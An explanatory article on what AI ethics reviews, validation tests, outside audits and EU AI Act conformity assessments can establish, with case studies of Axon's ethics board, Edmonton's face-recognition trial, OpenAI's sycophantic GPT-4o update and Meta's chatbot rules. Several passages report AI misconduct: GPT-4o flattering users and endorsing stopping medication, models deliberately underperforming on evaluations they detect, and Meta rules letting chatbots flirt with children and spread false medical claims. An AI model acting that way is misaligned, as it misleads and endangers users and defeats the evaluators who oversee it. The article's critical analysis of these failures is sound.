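# Ethics reviews, validation phases and outside reviews of deployed AI: what they can and cannot establish

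## What ethics reviews, validation phases and outside reviews are meant to show

Organisations that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) often have a system reviewed before or after release, and often cite the result when the public, customers or regulators raise doubts. An *ethics review* assesses whether anyone should build, sell or use the system, and under what conditions. Some companies keep a standing *ethics board* for this, which can usually only advise. A *validation phase* is a period of testing to find out whether the system does what its users and the people it affects need in real use. In an outside or *third-party review*, a body that neither built nor uses the system examines it, most often to check whether the organisation's claims about it are true.

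A good answer to one of these questions leaves the others open. For example, the managers of a town swimming pool might consider buying cameras that scan the water and buzz a lifeguard's wristband when a swimmer seems to be in trouble. An ethics review would consider whether the pool should film people in swimwear at all, and whether the council may cut a lifeguard's post once the cameras are up. Validation would test whether the wristband buzzes in time on a crowded Saturday with the sun on the water. If the manufacturer advertises that the cameras caught every one of 300 staged drownings, an outside reviewer can ask for the trial records and check. Even if the advertisement is accurate, the cameras could still be useless on a crowded Saturday, and even if they work well then, the town might not want them.

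Engineers further divide testing into *verification*, which checks a system against its written specification, and validation, which checks it against the need it is meant to meet. The software engineer Barry Boehm described the difference as building the product right versus building the right product. Suppose the pool's contract requires an alarm within ten seconds of a body coming to rest on the bottom. A technician with a weighted mannequin and a stopwatch can verify that in a morning. But a drowning swimmer is often upright and near the surface, so a system could meet every line of the contract and still miss most of the people it is meant to protect. Verification would not reveal this problem, because the mistake is in the specification.

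Validation also has to cover how people respond to the system. The cameras give each swimmer a score, and the manufacturer sets a *threshold* above which the wristband buzzes. A lower threshold catches more swimmers in trouble but also produces more *false positives*, or false alerts. After enough of them, a lifeguard may stop looking up, and the manufacturer cannot learn from recorded footage whether this will happen. A model trained at one pool also may not work at a deeper one with different lighting, so researchers ask for *external validation*, a test on data from a different place or period than the data used to build the model.

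Who does the checking also matters. The pool's own staff know where the glare falls and can open every log, but they answer to the manager who bought the cameras. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off between outsiders, who may lack critical data, and insiders, who may have a conflict of interest. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that the public trusts internal checks less partly because organisations carry them out in very different ways and rarely tell outsiders the results. Kim and colleagues define "third-party" as external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include a colleague from another department. A body that neither built nor uses the system meets a stricter standard, but the organisation under review usually still pays it and gives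 it the list of questions.

An *audit* is a third-party review against stated criteria. Kim and colleagues distinguish it from assurance, as business accounting does. An audit checks a company's statements against its records, while assurance also examines the processes that produced those records. At the pool, an auditor would confirm that 300 staged drownings took place and that the alarm sounded each time. An assurance reviewer would also ask who chose the trials and whether anyone discarded inconvenient ones. Assurance depends on the assumption that a sound process produces a sound system, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that rigorous evidence for this would require long studies across several fields.

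### Scope, access and authority

How much a reader can conclude from a review depends on its scope, access and authority. *Scope* is the set of questions, systems, uses and dates that the reviewer must cover. *Access* is the data, documents, people and systems that the reviewer may examine. *Authority* is what the conclusion can compel, from nothing to stopping a deployment. An organisation can fix the authority in advance by setting a *release gate*, a point that a system may not pass until it meets stated conditions.

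Suppose a local newspaper reports that pool staff have been sharing clips of swimmers. The council hires a law firm to examine whether the camera manufacturer kept to the storage terms of its contract between January and March. The firm reads the contract and the deletion logs and interviews two managers. It does not watch any footage, because the swimmers never agreed to that. It correctly finds no breach. The council then announces that an independent review has found no wrongdoing in the use of the cameras, and the newspaper runs a headline that the cameras are safe. But the firm examined only whether the manufacturer met the storage terms during those three months, not whether staff had shared clips.

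Everyone in this story may have been honest, and there are decent reasons for narrow terms. A precise question can get a definite answer quickly and at a known cost, whereas a firm that had to decide whether the cameras were "acceptable" would mostly be giving its opinion. The harm comes when people repeat the conclusion without the terms. A finding of "no evidence" is especially easy to misread this way, because it depends on how the reviewer searched as well as on what there was to find. A reviewer who cannot open the footage will find no evidence of misuse in it whether or not misuse took place. Accountants partly address this problem by grading how much assurance their opinions give, and researchers have proposed similar levels for audits of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

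### What a clean test can prove

Tests have a scope as well, and here arithmetic can set the limits. Say the manufacturer's advertisement is accurate: 300 staged drownings and no misses. If the cameras miss a swimmer with probability *p*, and each trial is independent of the rest, the chance of a clean run of *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, so that (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

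*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. The operator of a pool with a couple of emergencies a year might accept that. For a system used a million times, the same record is consistent with up to 10,000 failures.

The rule came into general use through medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to fellow surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They credited the formula to the statistician James Hanley and recommended it for samples larger than 30. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact form, 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*), where *c* is the level of confidence and *n* is the number of trials. At 95% confidence, bringing the bound below 10% takes 29 trials without a failure, compared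 with 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the bound requires about ten times as many trials, so a bound of one in a million would need about three million.

People misread the bound in both directions. It is an upper limit on the failure rate, so the actual rate may be zero. But a run without failures doesn't show that the rate is probably zero, because a system that fails once in 200 uses will get through 300 trials without a failure about 22% of the time. The 95% describes the reliability of the method. The probability that this particular system fails less than 1% of the time also depends on what else is known about it, so it may not be 95%.

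*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs about a model. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. Kaur uses 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench, and compares two hypotheses about a model, one with twice the harm rate of the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a test with no failures makes the higher rate about 14 times less likely relative to the lower one, so someone who began at even odds should end up giving the higher rate a probability of about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result only lowers that probability from 50% to about 44%. A benchmark of modest size can therefore provide good evidence about common harms. In Kaur's 1% case, even one failure would still favour the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about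 five on average. For rare harms, a test of that size with no failures is close to worthless as evidence. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

Rare harms matter because of the scale of use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) compares evaluations of hundreds or thousands of queries with deployed language models that process billions a day. The paper's method partly addresses this gap. It measures how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, not just whether it did, and extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small set to the riskiest in a large deployment. The forecasts can still vary with the choice of test queries.

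Kaur's reasoning also applies to reviews by people, and it shows why access matters. The value of a clean result depends on how much more likely the procedure is to report trouble when there is some than when there is none. If the pool's law firm had a 90% chance of finding a real breach and almost no chance of inventing one, a clean report would cut the odds of a breach to about 10% of what they were. If poor access lowered the firm's chance of finding a breach to 10%, a clean report would only cut the odds to about 90% of what they were, even if it were worded identically.

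### When the trials do not resemble real use

All of these figures assume that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate, as *R-BED* states for its own figures. Three hundred drops of the same mannequin in the same lane on one quiet day are closer to one trial than to 300. More such trials would not help, since even a million would put a very tight bound on the failure rate in those conditions rather than in operation.

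A test that was representative when it was run can stop being so within months. New users arrive, such as a toddlers' class in a pool where the trials used adult-sized mannequins. The manufacturer updates the software, and the trial records then describe a version no longer in use. Lifeguards who have come to trust the wristband may scan the water less, so a swimmer the system misses may die when a lifeguard would once have noticed, even though the cameras perform exactly as they did in the trials. People who gain by defeating a system, as with fraud detection, will look for the cases that the testers left out.

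According to Kaur, an evaluation has to resemble real use, have a large enough sample, and measure performance that carries over to material outside the test, so that a pass shows more than having learned to pass. The third condition is harder to meet with AI models than with pool cameras because, as Kaur notes, models can deliberately underperform on evaluations that they detect. Kaur also points out that a measured harm rate depends on the prompts and the scoring rule as well as the model.

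The formula also counts every unnoticed failure as a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to check any claim of zero adverse events by asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. The same questions apply when a hospital or police force reports no complaints about an AI system.

### Where the practices come from

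Modern ethics review began with research on human beings. In 1966 the US Public Health Service started to refuse grants for such research unless a committee at the applicant's institution had reviewed the plan. In 1972 the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the same service had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and two years later Congress put committee review into law. The World Medical Association added independent committees to its Declaration of Helsinki in 1975. A research ethics committee can stop a study from starting, although few researchers have measured how well committees protect the people in the studies. Company ethics boards copied this model, but most have no veto. Products are also harder to review than studies, which have a written plan and an end date, because products change from month to month and people use them in ways that nobody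 proposed.

Validation owes more to product testing. Underwriters Laboratories, an American company backed by insurers, was testing electrical goods for fire risk in the 1890s. Testing of medicines took longer to develop. According to Kaur, early drug approvals relied on the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, led to the modern demand for trials large enough to support a claim of safety.

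The outside review descends from the financial audit, which British law first required of registered companies in 1844. Financial auditors work with rules that thousands of companies share and with records that companies keep partly for auditors to read. AI audits so far have little of what makes financial audits dependable. Verma and colleagues, who quote the accounting scholar Michael Power's description of audit as "an active process of making things auditable", find that AI developers' documentation is often incomplete or substandard. Training and accreditation for AI auditors are also at an early stage, according to Kim and colleagues.

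### What the law requires

Most ethics boards and outside reviews of AI are voluntary, but New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms. The broadest law is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, and others have uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk use. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

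Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including education, employment, credit and much of law enforcement. No *notified body*, the Act's term for an independent assessor designated by a member state, takes part. The procedure is in Annex VI, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider confirms that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process matches the documentation. Much of this is verification. Verma and colleagues write as though notified bodies evaluated hiring and education systems before deployment, but the text of the Act contradicts this. Once the rules apply, an employer who buys CV-sorting software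 with a CE mark will know that the maker has declared it compliant, but not whether anyone else has checked it.

Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are official technical standards that carry a presumption of compliance, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise a notified body, which is an outside assessor, examines the quality management system and the technical documentation under the procedure in the European Commission's text of *Annex VII*. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority does this instead. The standards are late, and only one, on quality management, had appeared according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in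 October 2026. If the rest are still missing when the rules begin to apply, and the Commission has issued no specifications in their place, biometric providers will need an outside assessor.

The law for a regulated product determines how AI inside it is assessed, and the assessment may or may not involve an outsider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes clear that manufacturers need not choose third-party assessment just because a product contains high-risk AI.

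The Act requires a new conformity assessment when a system is substantially modified. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Act's closest equivalent to an ethics review is the fundamental rights impact assessment, also a self-assessment, which some deployers, mainly public bodies, must carry out before they use a high-risk system. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other seven areas of Annex III, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

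None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation's stated reasons are the missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

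## Axon's ethics board: face recognition on police cameras and Tasers on drones

Axon Enterprise is an Arizona company that makes the Taser, a weapon that disables people with an electric shock, and it is the dominant US supplier of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an AI Ethics Board of outsiders to advise it on new products. According to The Markup's 2023 article *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, the board's dozen members in 2022 were academics, attorneys, activists and former law enforcement officials. Barry Friedman, a law professor who founded the Policing Project at New York University, chaired the board.

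The board could only advise Axon, but it had a wide scope and better access than most outside reviewers get. Members learned what the company was thinking of building, often long before customers did, and they could publish their views. Friedman told The Markup that the board's operating principles required Axon to consult it before announcing a plan such as the armed drone.

The board's first report, in June 2019, dealt with face recognition, which compares a face in an image with a database of known faces. On a body camera, the software could check everyone an officer passes. The board concluded that the technology was not yet reliable enough to ethically justify this use. It wanted much better accuracy, equal performance across races and genders, and a democratic process that gave the public a say before any police force adopted it. Axon agreed not to sell face matching on its cameras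 for the time being but continued its research.

Members later listed other results in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022): Axon had withdrawn a new tool for collecting data from social media sites, supported legislation on licence plate readers, and created a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. The members wrote this list while resigning in protest, and they acknowledged in the same statement that Axon had rejected their advice on other occasions. This makes it less likely that they overstated the board's influence, although people who have given years to a board have some reason to do so.

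### The vote on the drone

Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering Project ION, the company's plan for a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. Axon proposed a narrow pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. The members knew Axon could go ahead whatever they advised, so they worked out the conditions for a responsible pilot as well as deciding whether to support one.

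The former members later described these conditions in a summary of their report on the project. They decided that Axon should never release a drone with an autonomous weapon and should require officers to try to calm a situation before using force. Police agencies would also need authorisation from a legislature before using the drone. The full report, published in January 2023, also called for accuracy and safety thresholds and for written policies inside each police department.

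In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. According to the Policing Project summary, the majority took seriously the possibility that an officer with a Taser drone might not need to shoot, and accepted that Axon was willing to adopt meaningful safeguards. But police had already misused ordinary Tasers against children, elderly people and people under restraint. A literature review that the board commissioned found mixed evidence on whether Tasers change how often police use force. Members also expected police to use the drones disproportionately against Black people and other marginalised groups.

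The majority's decisive concern was that some US police agencies fail to enforce their own policies or hold officers accountable, so a policy meant as a safeguard would do little there. Trials showing that the drone flew safely and hit its target every time would not have addressed this objection. The pilot could have addressed it only in part, because an agency that volunteers for a closely watched trial is likely to follow the rules better than a typical customer.

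There is also a reasonable case for the four who voted the other way, although the summary does not give their individual reasons. The evidence on Tasers and the use of force was mixed, and a small pilot under strict conditions is one way to improve it. Refusing every pilot until policing improves could delay the technology indefinitely, while police continue to shoot people whom a drone might have stopped. The disagreement was partly about how much a company can control a weapon after selling it.

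### The announcement and the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to install in schools and other places at risk of mass shootings, with surveillance cameras around them streaming in real time. The board had never evaluated this use. Its members were just beginning to write their public report on the much narrower police pilot. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, not to go public without consulting the board.

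Nine of the twelve members announced their resignation on 6 June. Only eight had voted against the pilot, in a vote that Axon ignored, so at least one member who had supported it also resigned. The nine wrote that they had warned Axon for years against real-time, persistent surveillance, and that the company had broken its commitment to consult them. They also thought the drone had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings.

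Smith argued that the drones would act quickly, like a building's sprinklers, which start before the firefighters arrive. His 2019 book *The End of Killing* describes a fictional attack on a daycare centre in which software detects the gunfire and releases a small drone stationed in the room. Police operating the drone remotely can disable the attacker within about two seconds of the first shot. In Smith's design, software would detect the gunshots and launch the drone, but a person would decide whether to fire, as the board had demanded.

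Axon also argued that remote weapons would save lives in ordinary policing. It analysed the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings and estimated that a better handheld Taser could reduce such deaths by around 40%. It said a drone could likely have replaced lethal force in 57% of the cases, and the two together might avert up to 72%. US police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, so even a small fraction of that reduction would save many lives.

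Axon did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. The analysis estimated how many shootings a drone could have replaced, but the number of lives saved would also depend on whether a drone was nearby, ready and worked. The estimate also leaves out any extra force police might use because a drone makes force easier to use. The former members raised this possibility in their 2023 report, which argued that operators who see people as figures on a screen may feel less responsible for hurting them. The 72% concerned shootings by police, which the board had considered, and did not support the plan for schools.

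The former members also objected that in schools, microphones listening for gunshots could raise false alarms and would intrude on privacy, and that more surveillance could lead to more punishment for minor offences. They noted that Black students are four times more likely than others to attend a heavily surveilled school. The board's year of work on police drones had not required it to answer these questions about schools, so Axon could not honestly have cited even a 12–0 vote for the pilot in support of the school plan.

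### After the board

Axon paused the drone programme after the resignations brought public criticism that the company could not easily ignore. The 8–4 vote alone had not achieved this. But members can resign only once, and those who left could no longer see what Axon planned to do next.

In September 2022 Axon introduced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, made up of academics and community leaders. It advises on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. In 2023 The Markup found no public reports from the council on Axon's website and no copy of its operating principles. The old board's reports were also no longer on the site, and Axon declined to make council members available for interviews.

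Axon kept considering armed drones. In April 2023 its leadership described "less-lethal robotic payloads" as a longer-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Some of Sky-Hero's machines could already distract people with a bang as loud as a semiautomatic rifle. A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that Axon abandon Taser drones and complained that Smith had not committed to heeding the new council either. Axon replied that the technology could save lives and promised never to build lethal drones. In September 2023 a spokesperson said the company had no armed drone for sale and was still exploring the concept.

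Axon's business in unarmed drones has grown since then. In 2024 it bought Dedrone, which makes systems that detect and stop other people's drones. Axon also works with the manufacturer Skydio on drones that fly to emergencies ahead of officers. *U.S.-based companies lobby police departments across Canada about body cameras* (Azizi Kashi, 2026) lists drones among Axon's products, alongside cameras and evidence-management software. The board's advice concerned weapons on drones, so this business does not contradict it.

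### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

On 2 December 2025 police in Edmonton, in the Canadian province of Alberta, announced the world's first test of Axon's face-recognition body cameras, which began the next day. According to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), up to 50 officers would wear the cameras for the rest of the month, and the software would run whenever a camera was actively recording. Officers would get no alerts on duty. Specially trained colleagues would later check possible matches against the footage.

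The software looked for people on two watch lists. One had 6,341 people whom police had flagged under categories such as "violent or assaultive", "escape risk" and "high-risk offender", and the other had 724 more people wanted on at least one serious criminal warrant. *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald, says the cameras would look for faces only in daylight, and Edmonton gets less than eight hours of daylight a day in December. Kurt Martin, the acting superintendent in charge, said the police wanted to learn how light and cold affected the results.

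Hiding the matches protected the public from some of the harm an untested system can do, because no officer could stop someone because of a false match. It also limited what the trial could show. According to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*, the trial tested the equipment, not how officers would use it. An officer who hears that the person ahead may be "armed and dangerous" might call for help or might reach for a gun. A trial in silent mode cannot show which is more likely, or whether the alerts make officers safer, which was the reason police gave for wanting them.

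Even the technical results would need careful reading. Officers who check the software's possible matches can count how many were wrong, but nobody can count the people it missed unless someone finds them in the footage by other means. Without that search, the trial will measure false alarms much more reliably than misses.

Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said it was not a product launch. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* quotes a statement in which he wrote that Axon had paused in 2019 "because the technology was not ready for responsible use", and that the technology had since become significantly more accurate. Friedman wanted Axon to publish the evaluations behind this claim. He told the Associated Press that a pilot was a great idea, but that this one lacked transparency and accountability. Axon acknowledged that distance,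 lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, so by its own account it had not fully met the board's demand for equal performance. It also declined to name the supplier of the face-matching model, which made it harder for outsiders to look up the model's results in other tests.

### The privacy assessment

For projects this sensitive, Alberta requires public bodies to submit a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to personal information. At 9:45 a.m. on 2 December, the police announced that they had submitted theirs to the province's information and privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, "to make sure" the trial was fair and lawful. McLeod's office said it received the document that afternoon, according to an Edmonton Journal report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*.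 The office also warned that the trial might end before the review did.

McLeod objected that the law has no exemption for pilots. The police replied that the regulations require them to submit an assessment but not to wait for a response. Both statements could be true. But if the police are right about the regulations, they only have to notify the regulator and can go ahead without its approval. Submitting the assessment would then give the public no reason to think that anyone independent has found the project acceptable.

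The Edmonton Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the force, had looked at the project in September 2025. Its chair, Ben Henderson, later said it had no objections because the project was only a proof of concept to collect data for further assessment. That is a reasonable ground for allowing a small test, but the commission's consent is not evidence for or against ever using the system on patrol.

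More details came out in April 2026, after journalists obtained internal emails and documents. CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* (2026) identified the supplier as Corsight AI and reported a "critical fault" in the system. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, the fault stopped all face matching for a week. That was a substantial loss of data for a trial planned to last about four weeks. In January the police asked for three more weeks, but it is unclear whether they got them. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) adds that the records contained language that could allow the sharing of sensitive data.

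The documents did not settle whether the trial was legal. The police acknowledged in their assessment that Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms limits the collection of biometric data, but believed that strict controls would make the cameras lawful. Kate Robertson, a lawyer and researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), she called it probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada. Henderson disagreed with her about the law.

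In mid-April, McLeod was still reviewing the assessment, more than four months after receiving it, and the police had not yet issued the report that Henderson expected before any further action. Neither the report nor a decision by McLeod appears to have come out since. The Edmonton Police Commission's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2026) for January list no item on face recognition, nor do its minutes for February or April, but the commissioners also met in private on those days and may have discussed it then. Outsiders can't tell whether the cameras worked until the police publish their results.

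Axon told Global News that it has a set of guiding principles and the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council (*‘Need to do things differently’*, 2026). It has not said publicly whether it asked the council about Edmonton or, if it did, what the council advised.

### How much the board changed

The ethics board advised against face recognition in June 2019, and Axon first tested it with working officers in December 2025. One could credit the board with that delay of about six and a half years. Axon followed the board's advice a year before Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling face recognition to US police during the 2020 protests. Because Axon had made its commitment public, critics could also hold the company to it when Axon changed its position.

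But most of the board left in June 2022, and Axon stayed out of the market for another three and a half years. Axon may still have been keeping the promise that the board had obtained, or it may have had other reasons to wait. Several states and dozens of cities in the US tried to restrict police face recognition during this period. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, says that it could also put the technology on body cameras but has chosen not to use it to identify people proactively. This suggests that Axon might have held back for some of those years even without its board's advice. The board therefore delayed Axon's use of the technology by six and a half years at most, and probably by less. Axon's laboratory research continued throughout.

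A less generous interpretation is that Axon listened to the board only when the advice suited its business. In 2019 face recognition was unreliable and unpopular, so Axon may have lost little by giving it up. Smith had promoted the idea of the drone in a book, and Axon overrode the board on it. But this interpretation can be made to fit almost any outcome. When Axon paused the drone after the resignations, one could say that bad publicity had made the pause good for business.

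A fair test would need a case in which Axon gave up a product it expected to be profitable, under pressure from no one but the board. The social media tool, which Axon made and then withdrew, may be such a case, but we don't know what the company expected to earn from it or who else had complained. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that the board could influence Axon while the company was undecided but could not restrain a chief executive who had made up his mind.

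Two other technology companies ended their outside panels. Google announced an eight-member council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, before it had met, after more than 2,000 employees demanded the removal of one member over her views on transgender people and immigration. DeepMind Health, the medical arm of Google's London AI company, gave its panel of independent reviewers much better terms in 2016. The reviewers had a budget, hired their own lawyers and security testers, and published two annual reports. In the second, they warned that the company might gain excessive monopoly power. But a regulator, the UK's Information Commissioner, made the ruling in 2017 that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. The panel ended when Google took over DeepMind's health work in late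 2018. Its budget and freedom to publish had made its reports more credible, but they gave it no say in whether it continued.

Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine members who resigned from Axon's board, concluded that "law needs to be a backstop" for ethics advice. How much a law helps depends on whether it requires police to wait for a regulator's answer before using a technology. Alberta had a privacy law and a commissioner to apply it, but Edmonton's officers began wearing the cameras the day after the commissioner's office received the assessment.

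## Internal launch reviews at OpenAI and Meta

Unlike Axon's outside board, which could only advise against a product, reviewers inside a company can sometimes hold back a launch, but they work for the people who want it to happen. In 2025, OpenAI and Meta each disowned something that their internal reviews had approved. OpenAI had a written rule against the behaviour that caused its problem, but didn't test for it. Meta's written rules allowed the behaviour that caused its own problem, so better testing against those rules would not have helped.

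### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. People posted conversations in which it praised absurd business plans and congratulated someone for giving up their medication. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act impulsively, which raised concerns about mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

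By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong with the model. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The fault came from training by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

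OpenAI's first public explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy was brief, and the commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called it "paper thin". The second, on 2 May, described the launch checks and why they had missed the problem.

### What each check measured

OpenAI's *offline evaluations* run a model on prepared questions, without live users. They covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. The update generally did well, including on the tests of behaviour, but none of the tests used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but this research was not yet part of the launch process.

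Expert testers also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". They were experienced designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The testers did not name sycophancy as a problem. Some worried more about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off.

The safety evaluations could block a launch. They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but also the model's answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination (confidently making up facts), but mainly to track its overall progress. For models that might be among the most capable, it added red-teaming and checks for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Few of these checks would detect a model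 that flattered a well-meaning user about a bad idea.

The last step was an *A/B test*, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the update. But a rating records how someone feels about an answer at that moment, and a person whose business plan the model has just praised may not regret following the advice until months later. OpenAI had also used the same kind of rating as a reward in training, so a good score in the A/B test partly confirmed that the training had worked as intended and did not show that the update was good for users.

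### Weighing the numbers against the testers

OpenAI then had to decide whether the good scores outweighed the vague unease of some of its testers. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

The decision to launch was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. The testers could not identify the fault, so nobody knew what to fix or what result would resolve their concern. Experts can also dislike a change of tone that most users would welcome. If any tester's discomfort could stop a launch, OpenAI would delay many good updates.

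But good scores were no reason to dismiss the testers' concern if a sycophantic model would have got them too. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious fault in how they treat users, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the probability of a fault from 5% to about 17%. Suppose also that 60% of sound updates do well in the A/B test, but 90% of the faulty ones do, because people enjoy flattery. A good result then raises the probability further, to 24%, so the users' enthusiasm should have made OpenAI slightly more worried about this particular fault.

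The update would still probably be fine, but a 24% chance of a serious fault is a good reason to spend another week testing a product with 500 million users. In this example, testers would feel uneasy about 23% of updates. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so holding back every update that worried testers would have caused about one delay a year. OpenAI's account does not include how often its testers had raised similar concerns about updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot redo the calculation with real figures.

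In response, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement or indirect measurements, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The sycophancy tests address a known fault, while giving more weight to testers' judgement could help with the next one, if managers are willing to act on a complaint that nobody can yet quantify.

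### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, which carried the report, says the document ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviour. It allowed Meta's chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. Global News reported that the document also allowed them to give false medical information and argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

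Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to the document. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and said that including them had been an error. Senator Edward Markey, who had warned Meta about chatbots and minors in 2023, called this "inexplicable" in a letter to the company and urged it to keep minors away from the chatbots altogether.

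If the passages were a mistake, several departments had either not read them or not seen what was wrong with them. Otherwise, the reviewers had considered the behaviour and accepted it. In either case, their approval was poor evidence that the rules were fit for children. The list of approvers also does not show which passages each person examined, or whether anyone objected and was overruled. In a document of this length, a lawyer might check for legal liability and an engineer might check that the rules were workable, each assuming that someone else had considered the children.

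Meta's experience with social media may help explain how such a rule got through. Evelyn Douek, who studies tech companies' speech rules at Stanford Law School, pointed out in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) that allowing a user to post troubling material is different from producing it. A social network has reason to leave up some posts it dislikes, because removing them restricts what its users can say, but that reason hardly applies to a company's own chatbot. Reviewers used to judging whether material was bad enough to forbid may have applied the same test to the chatbot, when they should have asked whether Meta's product ought to say it at all.

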